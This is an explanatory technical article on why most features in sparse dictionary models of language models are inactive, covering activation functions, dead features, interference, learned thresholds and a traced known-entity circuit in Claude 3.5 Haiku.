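# Inactive and sub-threshold features in sparse dictionary models of language models

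## How a sparse dictionary decides which features are active

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions that researchers train to describe the internal state of a language model. That state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean much on their own. The dictionary rewrites the list as a weighted sum of a small number of directions, picked from tens of thousands or even millions. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as Polish surnames or classical Chinese prose. Each unit of the dictionary is called a feature, and the idea it may stand for is called a concept. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are the two main kinds of sparse dictionary.

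Almost every feature is inactive on any given input. Most analyses leave out the inactive features, and researchers disagree about whether that is safe. Some researchers think the small values of inactive features are mostly noise. Others point to cases where a feature's inactivity explains the model's answer, because other features suppressed it. Another criticism is that standard dictionaries discard meaningful negative values, because their activations cannot go below zero. The disagreement is about how to treat the pre-activation, the number that a feature's encoder computes before an activation function determines whether the feature is active.

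### The residual stream and the two kinds of dictionary

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, stress that both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. The vector at any depth is therefore a running sum, called the residual stream, of the original token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

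Models appear to represent more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions, which is possible only if the directions for different concepts overlap. Reading off one concept therefore also picks up small traces of others, called interference.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a state x, encodes it as feature activations, and tries to rebuild x from them. In the formulation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the three steps are

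$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}} \qquad \text{(pre-activations)}$$

$$f = \sigma(z) \qquad \text{(activations)}$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} \qquad \text{(reconstruction)}$$

Each feature has one row of the encoder matrix, its encoder direction, and one column of the decoder matrix, its decoder direction. The pre-activation of feature i is the dot product of its encoder direction with the state, plus a bias, and can be positive or negative. The activation function σ turns the pre-activations into activations, most of which are zero. The decoder then adds up the decoder directions, each scaled by its feature's activation, so a feature with zero activation contributes nothing to the reconstruction, however close it came to being active. The error term is x − x̂, the state minus its reconstruction.

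A transcoder uses the same equations with a different target. Its input is the state that enters an MLP, and its training rewards it for matching the MLP's output. An SAE thus describes a state, while a transcoder imitates a step of computation, and this makes it possible to trace one feature's effect on another. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one's pre-activation, on the same token, is a product of two factors:

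$$\text{contribution} = f_{\text{earlier}} \times \left(d_{\text{earlier}} \cdot e_{\text{later}}\right)$$

Here d is the earlier feature's decoder direction and e is the later feature's encoder direction. Their dot product is the same on every input (the simplest case of a virtual weight), and only the earlier feature's activation changes. An earlier feature that is off therefore contributes zero, whatever its pre-activation was.

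In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) extended the design to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with this transcoder gives a replacement model, in which researchers can follow chains of features from prompt to answer. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a varied set of test prompts.

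### Four activation functions

The oldest choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive pre-activations and sets negative ones to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain its weakness with a toy case in which a feature's pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, but not always negative, when the concept is absent. ReLU keeps the low positive values, which are false positives. Lowering the bias removes them but also shrinks every genuine activation by the same amount. Their remedy, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own positive threshold θ, learned in training. It leaves pre-activations above θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

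*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adopted TopK, which keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The threshold a feature must exceed therefore depends on the other features' pre-activations and varies from token to token.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, loosened this rule. During training, they keep the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can have many more active features than others. After training, they switch to a single fixed threshold so that a token's active features don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. They estimate this threshold by taking the smallest activation kept in each batch and averaging across batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same two-stage method. According to a 2025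 LessWrong post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most practitioners prefer BatchTopK to JumpReLU because it is much easier to train.

An invented example with six features shows how much the set of active features depends on the activation function. The JumpReLU thresholds are in brackets. The BatchTopK column assumes that the batch contains one other token, whose only positive pre-activations are 0.5 and 0.2.

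| Feature | Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU (threshold) | TopK, k = 2 | BatchTopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 (1.0) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 (1.2) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 (0.5) | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 (0.4) | 0 | 0 |
| E | −0.2 | 0 | 0 (0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| F | −1.5 | 0 | 0 (0.7) | 0 | 0 |

Feature C is active under three of the functions and inactive under TopK, where B outranks it. Under JumpReLU, C is active at 0.6 while B is inactive at 0.9, because B's threshold is higher. Under BatchTopK, whether a feature is active also depends on the other tokens in the batch. If the other token had pre-activations of 3.1, 2.0 and 1.4, those three and A's 2.4 would fill the four places, and B and C would both be inactive even though nothing in their own token had changed. Whether a feature is inactive therefore depends on both the model's state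 and the activation function, and a pre-activation of 0.6 means little until one knows which function was applied.

In the equations above, "pre-activation" means the raw, signed value. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses the term for the value after a ReLU has set negative numbers to zero. Under that definition, E and F would both have a pre-activation of zero, and the difference between them would be lost before selection.

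### Why most features are off

Most concepts are rare in text. A feature for Polish surnames is irrelevant to the great majority of tokens, and activating it on them would make the reconstruction worse.

Training adds a second pressure. The loss for a JumpReLU autoencoder is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_0$$

where the second term counts the active features and charges λ for each, whatever its size. Activating a feature pays only if it lowers the squared error by more than λ, so training favours leaving out a concept that is present but faint. ReLU autoencoders usually carry an L1 penalty instead, which charges in proportion to the size of the activation and so shrinks the large values along with the small ones. TopK needs no penalty, because k is a hard budget. Ameisen and colleagues used a penalty that rises with the activation and then levels off, which behaves for large activations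 much like a charge per feature.

A dictionary's L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Dividing L0 by the total number of features gives the share active on an average token, which is also the share of tokens on which the average feature fires. Recent papers presenting dictionaries for open models include *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), both from Alibaba, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), from Google.

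| Dictionaries | Language model | Features | L0 | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope*, SAEs | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | 0.06% to 0.3% |
| He and colleagues, SAEs | Qwen3-1.7B | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 | 0.1% to 1% |
| McDougall and colleagues, SAEs | Gemma 3 | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | 0.001% to 0.9% |
| Ameisen and colleagues, largest cross-layer transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | low hundreds (target) | about 0.001% or less |

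In the Anthropic transcoder, about 29,999,800 features are inactive on a typical token. Even in a small dictionary, inactive features outnumber active ones by about a hundred to one.

These are averages, and individual tokens vary widely around them. In a BatchTopK model, Bussmann and colleagues found tokens with a single active feature and others with more than 80. A cluster of tokens with few active features came from the marker that opens a text, where the state holds little information. Features also differ in how often they fire. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a few fire on more than 10% of tokens, though these made up less than 0.06% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000. McDougall and colleagues could eliminate such features by adding a penalty aimed at them.

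### Features that never fire

A feature that is off on one token may fire on the next, whereas a dead feature never fires at all. In practice this definition needs a cut-off, and Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens. Dead features were a serious problem in dictionaries for language models in 2024. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive, and in their own experiments up to 90% of features died when they took no countermeasures. With a better initialisation and an auxiliary loss that gives dead features a training signal, they reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

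Why features die was less clear. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, started from a puzzle: identical autoencoders had almost no dead features on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. They traced the difference to dimensions of the state that take a large and nearly constant value on every input. Write μ for the average state. At the start of training, when the biases are zero, the pre-activation of feature i with encoder direction w splits into two parts:

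$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{varies with the input}}$$

Suppose one input dimension is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. If a feature's encoder weight on that dimension is −0.01, the dimension adds about −10 to the feature's pre-activation on every token, and no ordinary input can bring the total above zero. If the weight is +0.01, the dimension adds about +10 and the feature fires on every token. So even before training starts, only features with a weight near zero on that dimension respond to what the text contains.

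The severity of the problem depends on γ, the size of the average state divided by the size of its variation from token to token. For features whose pre-activation never rises above zero, Simon and colleagues derive the expected share at initialisation:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 when one checks 100,000 samples. The formula gives practically no dead features at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and about 39% at γ = 15, with a ceiling of one half, since half of all random directions point the same way as the mean. TopK is harsher. A feature can have positive pre-activations on many inputs and still never rank among the k largest, because the features best aligned with the mean win every time. With 64 places for 8,192 features, the corresponding formula gives about 98% dead at γ = 15. Across 454 combinations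 of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ ranked the real death rates well: the rank correlation was 0.82 for features stuck below zero and 0.89 for those that always lose the TopK selection.

Training revives the two kinds of dead features at very different speeds. In synthetic data with γ = 20, features that were dead only because they were not selected began to fire within about 200,000 steps, as the dominant features shrank. Features stuck below zero receive no training signal of their own, so they can recover only once the autoencoder's shared bias has absorbed the mean. At γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps. Subtracting the mean from the start removes this delay. On AlphaFold3, it cut the share of features dead at initialisation from 98% to under 5%. It failed on one model in the suite, the genomic model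 Evo1, where 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variation and few features can rank high enough to be selected, whatever the mean.

An inactive feature in a recent language-model dictionary is seldom dead. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead features on every language model they tried, and *Qwen-Scope* reports a negligible number in almost all its dictionaries. Too high a learning rate or sparsity penalty can still kill features partway through training, so the number of dead features is worth checking.

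Part of a live feature's pre-activation may be a constant that doesn't depend on the current input, so the raw value has to be compared with the feature's usual range. For example, a value of −3 is notable for a feature that is usually at zero, but not for one that is usually at −3.

### Ways of being off

A feature that isn't dead can still be inactive for different reasons, and its pre-activation alone often doesn't distinguish them. This is easy to see with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed for a given prompt, so each feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions from earlier active features, the tokens and the error term.

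If the contributions are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1, the feature is undriven, meaning that nothing in the input pushes it towards firing. The total of 0.2 may be only interference. Because most concepts are rare, most of the millions of inactive features must be undriven.

If the contributions are +2.5 and −2.3, the total is again 0.2, but the feature is suppressed. Without the negative contribution from the other active feature, it would fire strongly. Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features that represent a familiar name suppress features for "can't answer".

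Both examples produce a sub-threshold value, a positive pre-activation too small to make the feature fire. The term describes only the size of the value, regardless of what produced it. Under JumpReLU, each feature has its own threshold, while under TopK the threshold is the k-th largest pre-activation on that token. A suppressed feature may not have a sub-threshold value. For example, contributions of +2.5 and −4.0 give a pre-activation of −1.5, so a search limited to sub-threshold values would miss the feature.

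A displaced feature is inactive although its concept is present, because another feature in the same dictionary represents that concept instead. The best-known form is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one would be expected to fire. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities that fires for all of them except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. A TopK budget can have a similar effect when two features describe nearly the same thing and only one is kept. Displacement and suppression both leave one feature on and a related one off, but suppression runs through the model's computation, from earlier features to later ones, whereas displacement comes from how training divided the concepts among features. In a different dictionary trained on the same model, the U.S. cities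 feature might fire on New York.

### Information, effect and explanation

Much of the argument about inactive features runs together three claims that need different evidence.

A pre-activation carries information if it can be used to predict something about the input. Gao and colleagues used this to test whether their dictionaries had captured known concepts. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or the language of a text, they fitted a simple classifier to one pre-activation at a time and kept the best. The test was not designed to measure how much the values below the cut contributed to the classifiers' success, and it cannot do so because the classifiers used values both above and below the cut.

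A causal effect is a stronger requirement, because changing the sub-threshold value must change what the model does next. In a replacement model the value has no effect, since the activation function sets it to zero. The original model has no such threshold, so its residual stream still contains whatever the encoder was reading, and later layers may or may not use it. The part that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct goes into the error term. A strong connection doesn't guarantee an effect either. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 Anthropic note, describes a one-layer model in which the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output favours the continuation "utions". That continuation never follows "IN" in the training text, other paths outweigh this weight's effect, and its measured influence on the predictions is about a thousand times smaller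 than that of the token's most effective weights.

A feature's inactivity explains an output only if the output would have been different had the feature fired, and if something about the input accounts for its not firing. The size of the pre-activation matters little. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, its "can't answer" features are off, which is part of why it answers. When the question is about an invented "Michael Batkin", they turn on. The explanation comes mainly from comparing the two prompts and identifying the contributions that kept the features off for Jordan. Training a classifier on their pre-activations would add little, as would testing whether their sub-threshold values reach later layers.

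## The view that values below threshold are mostly noise

Most dictionaries treat an inactive feature as if its concept were absent. The argument for this starts with interference: the directions of different concepts overlap, so inactive features throughout the dictionary would have small positive pre-activations even if all their concepts were absent.

### Superposition and interference

Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it with small networks that compressed 20 concepts of decreasing importance into five dimensions and then recovered them. When all the concepts were present on every input, a network kept only the most important ones. As the concepts became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When they were very rare, it stored all 20, in directions that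 overlapped enough to produce positive interference, and it also learned negative biases.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write out what a linear encoder reads. Let concept j have direction w and strength a, and let ξ be anything in the state that the concepts don't account for. Leaving out the bias, an encoder direction e for concept i gives

$$e_i \cdot x = \underbrace{(e_i \cdot w_i)\,a_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (e_i \cdot w_j)\,a_j}_{\text{interference}} + \underbrace{e_i \cdot \xi}_{\text{remainder}}$$

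If concept i is absent, the signal is zero and the whole reading comes from the other two terms. (Overlap also creates interference in the weights between features, which is a separate problem.)

The overlap has a lower limit. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between all pairs must add up to at least d(d − m)/m. With 65,536 concepts in 2,048 dimensions, the typical overlap is then at least 0.022. Even overlaps this small can matter because many concepts are present at once. If 80 of them are present at strength 1 and their overlaps with an absent concept vary independently in sign, the absent concept's reading will typically be about 0.2 above or below zero.

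A better linear encoder doesn't solve this. Shi and colleagues compare an encoder that reads along the concept directions with the best linear encoder, for concepts that vary equally and independently. When the directions are evenly spread, the best encoder has a much smaller average error, but it is just the original encoder scaled down by m/d, so the ratio of signal to interference is unchanged.

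A nonlinear activation function can recover a concept more accurately than any linear encoder. Suppose two concepts occupy opposite directions of a single dimension, and each is present at strength 1 with probability p. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear reading explains at most half of the variation in either concept, however rare the two are. Setting negative readings to zero raises that share to 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99% when p is 0.01. Errors occur only when both concepts are present and cancel out. In this example, the value after the activation function is a much better guide to the concept than the pre-activation, which is the best argument for discarding part of the encoder's output. The argument assumes that concepts have only positive strengths. Dictionaries that keep negative values, such as those in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), drop this assumption.

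### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two dimensions and three concepts, and each feature's encoder points along its concept's direction and has no bias. Only concept B is present, at strength 2, so the state is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).

| Feature | Direction | Pre-activation | Strength of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |

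Feature A reads 1.2 because its direction has an overlap of 0.6 with B's, and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Feature C reads −1.2 because its overlap with B is −0.6. The negative value reflects only the angle between the two directions. It doesn't mean that B is inhibiting C, because concept C isn't present in the state to be inhibited.

The same confusion can arise when researchers study inhibition inside a network. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) separates inhibition that a computation needs from inhibition that superposition causes. In its toy models, networks computed simple functions of six independent inputs through a hidden layer. As the layer narrowed, unrelated inputs had more influence on the outputs. The paper suggests that one sign of interference is a direction that affects several features rather than just one.

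Positive overlap does more damage in a ReLU dictionary than negative overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) calls positive overlap harmful interference because it makes spurious activations more likely. With ReLU, feature C is correctly zero, but feature A wrongly fires at 1.2. If each decoder direction equals the concept direction, the reconstruction is (2.4, 1.6) when the state is (1.2, 1.6), a squared error of 1.44. A threshold of 1.5 on feature A removes this error.

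That threshold causes errors on other inputs. If concept A is present alone at strength 1.2, feature A's pre-activation is again 1.2, and the threshold removes a real value. Because the pre-activation is the same in both cases, no rule based on it alone can get both right.

### False positives against shrinkage

Two Google DeepMind papers from 2024 used this overlap between genuine and spurious readings to argue for thresholds. The earlier one, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), starts from shrinkage, the bias toward smaller activations that an L1 penalty introduces. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and the penalty is λ = 1 per unit of activation. The activation f that minimises (1 − f)² + f is 0.5, half the true strength, even though f = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction.

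The paper attributes the problem to using one encoder output both to detect whether a concept is present and to estimate how strong it is, when only detection needs a sparsity penalty. A toy case quantifies the resulting trade-off in a ReLU between false positives and shrunken activations. When the concept is absent, the readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, representing interference from other concepts. When it is present, they have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5.

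If the ReLU's threshold is 0, the feature fires on half of the inputs where the concept is absent. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts this to 16% and misses 2% of the inputs where the concept is present. But a ReLU subtracts its threshold from every activation above it, so an activation of 2 becomes 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but distorts other values, so 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 leaves both values unchanged because it doesn't subtract the threshold.

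The Gated autoencoder uses one encoder path to determine which features are active and another to estimate their strengths, and it applies the sparsity penalty only to the first. Because the two paths share their directions, the encoder is mathematically equivalent to one with a JumpReLU. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, this design removed shrinkage and needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction.

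This is good evidence for thresholds, but weaker evidence that the discarded values are noise. When the researchers froze an ordinary autoencoder's directions and corrected only the estimated strengths, they recovered a small part of the improvement. Most of it came from learning better directions. Comparing dictionaries at equal sparsity also doesn't isolate the effect of discarding weak values, because a dictionary that drops a weak activation can activate another feature instead.

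The paper also reports the common observation that a feature's large activations tend to share one meaning, while those near zero are very noisy, and gives features for Arabic text and sentiment as examples. The researchers suspected that ReLU dictionaries have a mixture of genuine and spurious values near zero because avoiding that mixture would distort the large values.

The argument is stronger for rare concepts. In the toy case, the concept is present half the time, and about 6% of the readings between 0 and 1 are genuine. If the concept is present on 1% of inputs, which is still common by the standards of most dictionaries, the share falls to about one in 1,500, so treating all those readings as zero would almost never be wrong.

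But at 1%, the same calculation implies that 94% of the readings above 1 are spurious too. A feature like that would be useless, yet people can readily interpret the activations of many real features. Interference must therefore be smaller, relative to genuine values, than the toy case assumes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that they haven't tested it empirically and that it "could be totally off".

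### Training a threshold that has no gradient

A threshold is hard to train. Training adjusts each parameter according to the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as the parameter changes. If a feature's pre-activation is 0.8 and its threshold is 0.5, moving the threshold to 0.51 doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero. The loss stays the same until the threshold crosses the pre-activation, then jumps.

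In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by looking at the average loss over all inputs. Raising the threshold slightly pushes a few pre-activations below it, and the average changes smoothly with the number of inputs affected. For feature i, with decoder direction d and threshold θ, they derive

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

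The first term inside the outer brackets is the reconstruction accuracy lost when an activation at the threshold disappears. The second, λ, is the penalty saved. The factor p is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how many inputs a small change in the threshold affects. If the lost accuracy exceeds λ on average, training lowers the threshold. Otherwise, training raises it.

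No pre-activation in a batch is likely to equal the threshold exactly, so training estimates the expression from those within a narrow window around the threshold. After scaling the states to a mean squared length of 1, the researchers used a window 0.001 wide and batches of 4,096 tokens. Very few pre-activations fall in this window, so each estimate is noisy, but the threshold moves only slightly at each step and the noise averages out. The researchers also set negative pre-activations to zero before this calculation to keep them from biasing the estimate when a threshold is very close to zero.

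This procedure gives another reason to distrust sub-threshold values. A value below the threshold and outside the window has no effect on training, because it adds nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty and no gradient from either reaches the encoder. Nothing in training makes a value of 0.3 mean more than a value of 0.1. These values may still carry information, but only as a by-product of training the same encoder direction to measure the concept on inputs where the feature is active.

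JumpReLU remained in use in 2026. He and colleagues chose it for their Qwen3 dictionaries, with the same training method and the same window of 0.001. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) uses JumpReLU autoencoders with learned thresholds, trained on the older models GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from the same month, lists JumpReLU and TopK among the main kinds of sparse autoencoder.

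### The threshold as a price

If thresholds only filtered out interference, a dictionary without interference wouldn't need them. A short calculation shows that it would have them anyway. Take the loss from the JumpReLU paper, squared error plus λ for each active feature. Suppose that the decoder direction has length 1, that the concept is truly present at strength z, and that everything else left to reconstruct is orthogonal to it. The two options cost

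$$\text{drop the feature: } z^2 \qquad\qquad \text{keep the feature: } \lambda$$

plus an error from the orthogonal remainder that is the same either way. Keeping the feature pays only if z² is greater than λ, so the best threshold is

$$\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$$

The general formula in the JumpReLU paper gives the same answer under these assumptions. The rule is also older than sparse dictionaries for language models. *Beyond $\ell_1$ sparse coding in V1* (2023), a study of models of the visual cortex, uses a loss of the same form, and its threshold is also a square root.

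With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5. Leaving out a concept that is truly present at 0.4 adds 0.16 to the loss, while including it adds 0.25, so the dictionary sets it to zero. This happens even though there is no interference and the encoder measured the concept correctly.

Interference can be added to the calculation. Suppose that a share q of the readings at some value z are genuine, and that the rest are interference from concepts that other active features already reconstruct. Keeping a genuine reading saves z² and costs λ. Keeping a spurious one costs λ and also adds an error of z². On average, keeping the feature pays if

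$$(2q - 1)\,z^2 > \lambda$$

When λ is zero, this reduces to keeping a reading if it is more likely than not to be genuine, so the threshold only filters out noise. When q is 1, the threshold is √λ and comes entirely from the sparsity penalty. Real thresholds reflect both noise and the penalty. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 if all the readings at that level are genuine, 0.71 if three quarters are, and 1.12 if 60% are. You therefore can't tell from a threshold of 0.71 alone how much of it comes from interference, since a dictionary with no interference and λ = 0.5 would have the same threshold.

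Researchers often set the sparsity penalty indirectly. He and colleagues trained towards a target L0, the average number of active features, so the effective penalty was whatever brought the average close to that target. A faint concept can then count as absent in a dictionary with a low target and present in one with a higher target, although the language model is the same. In their experiments, a higher target generally preserved more of the model's performance when reconstructions replaced its original states. This suggests that the lower target left out something useful, although allowing more active features can improve a reconstruction even if the extra features don't match real concepts.

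### When too few features are active

Strong pressure toward sparsity also affects which features the dictionary learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained autoencoders on artificial data with known concepts. Their smallest example had five concepts in 20 dimensions, with two present on average. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started a second autoencoder from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the features for the other four concepts each took on a component of the first. When they reversed the correlations, the features took on a negative component instead.

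Mixing correlated concepts into one feature can lower reconstruction error. Suppose concepts A and B both have strength 1 and orthogonal directions, B is present 80% of the time that A is, and the dictionary can keep only one feature active. A feature that writes A alone leaves an average squared error of 0.8. One that writes A plus 0.8 of B leaves only 0.16, because B is usually present when A is. In a larger test with 50 concepts, 11 of them present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the L0 to 5. The trained autoencoder learned the wrong directions but had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the correct directions.

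This complicates the idea that sub-threshold readings are interference from superposition. The artificial concepts had orthogonal directions, so there was no superposition, and a correct feature would have read exactly zero whenever its concept was absent. But a mixed feature for A reads above zero when B occurs alone. Some of what looks like unavoidable noise in a real dictionary may therefore come from the L0 its makers chose.

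The same pattern appeared in language models. The researchers trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b and tested how well small groups of features could identify known concepts in more than 100 tasks. In the layers they highlighted, performance peaked at an L0 of about 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, and the researchers concluded that most are too sparse. The best value probably differs between models and layers, so 200 isn't a general target.

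Defenders of thresholding can draw part of a good reply from the same paper. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly states from one layer of Gemma-2-2b projected onto a dictionary's decoder directions, most of which should represent concepts absent from the input. The projections spread widely around zero at an L0 of 10 and clustered much more closely around it at an L0 of 200. On this reading, low-L0 dictionaries have bad features, and the remedy is to train better ones. Searching a bad dictionary's inactive features for lost concepts would mostly turn up the mixtures that training created.

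JumpReLU also seems fairly insensitive to the size of the penalty. On the artificial data, JumpReLU autoencoders settled near the correct L0 across a wide range of penalties. One explanation is that few values fall between the spurious and genuine ones, so raising the penalty moves the threshold through a nearly empty gap and changes little. The experiments used a penalty that levels off for large activations instead of a fixed penalty for each active feature, so √λ doesn't apply exactly, but the argument about the gap still does.

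The reply still has limits. At an L0 of 750, most projections in the Gemma dictionary were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group of large ones had appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some features and still too low for others. JumpReLU helps by giving each feature its own threshold, but the same penalty still applies to all of them.

### Faint concepts and interference

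Whether a gap exists depends on how models represent concepts. If a concept is either fully present or absent, as "this text is about basketball" might be, genuine values stay well above zero and a threshold can separate them cleanly from noise. If its strength varies continuously, some genuine values will fall below any positive threshold. In the Gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues guess that most concepts are essentially yes-or-no, but that models use the strength of the direction to represent confidence. If so, some of the weak values that a threshold removes could be genuine but low-confidence readings.

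The pre-activation alone can't distinguish such a judgement from interference, but comparing it with the active features can help. In the two-dimensional example, feature B at 2.0 accounts for the whole state, so subtracting its contribution reduces feature A's reading from 1.2 to 0. In the example with λ = 0.25, subtracting the other features leaves the faint concept's reading at 0.4. The JumpReLU training formula uses this corrected reading, d · (x − x̂), to determine whether an activation at the threshold is worth keeping.

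Interference depends on which other concepts are present, so it is not noise in the sense of random error, and a method that solves for all the concepts together can often remove it. Shi and colleagues compare how many dimensions different methods need to recover every possible combination of k present concepts. The number grows almost with the square of k for a single linear encoder, but roughly in proportion to k for methods that search for the sparsest explanation.

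No method can resolve some cases. For example, if three concepts point 120 degrees apart in a plane and all three are equally present, they cancel out, and the state is the same as if none were present. The correction also works only if the active features are right. If the dictionary's L0 is too low, x − x̂ contains every other concept the dictionary had to leave out, along with the errors of the mixed features, so a corrected reading of 0.4 may itself be interference.

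## The view that a feature's silence can explain an answer

Even if interference accounts for most sub-threshold values, it remains unclear why a particular feature is off or whether that matters. On the second view of inactive features, suppression by other features is part of how the model arrives at its answer, and an explanation that lists only the active features omits that suppression.

### The assumption behind circuit tracing

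Ameisen and colleagues raise the problem as a limitation of their method. They explain an output with an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its edges are the contributions between them.

An inactive feature has no node in the attribution graph, so the graph also omits the edges into it, including any large negative edge that kept it off. The suppressing feature may be missing too, because pruning removes nodes with little measured influence on the output, and that measure doesn't count the effect of keeping another feature off.

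Ameisen and colleagues write that their method assumes only active features are involved in producing a response, and that this "need not be the case". They can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand, but only if they already suspect that it matters. This loses part of the method's main advantage, which is that researchers can explore a graph without a hypothesis.

The difficulty remains when studying the weights across all prompts. Many of those weights are interference, and one obvious way to filter them is to keep only the weights between features that often fire together. This would discard the strongest inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely fire alongside it.

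### The known-entity circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) revealed the limitation in a study of how a model determines whether it can answer a question. The study traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball, a reasonable guess for a model trained to continue text, since a sport almost always comes next. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

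In the graph for the apology, features related to sport promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect and promotes the apology. These features fire in text where the assistant questions a premise or says that it lacks information. Some of their input comes from features that are active in user-assistant conversations generally, which suggests that the "can't answer" features are on by default. Some also comes from "unknown name" features, which likewise seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

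For Michael Jordan, the default has to be overridden. Features specific to Jordan activate more general features for known entities and for questions with known answers, and these general features have negative edges into the "can't answer" features. Every "can't answer" feature was either inactive or more weakly active than on the Batkin prompt. An ordinary attribution graph can show the weakened features, but the researchers had to add the inactive ones deliberately.

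They then tested the account by changing the features' activations in the original model.

| Question | Normal response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Apology | Activate known-answer and known-entity features | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Inhibit known-answer features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
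| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate unknown-name features | No refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Says it can't name one | Activate known-answer features | An invented answer |
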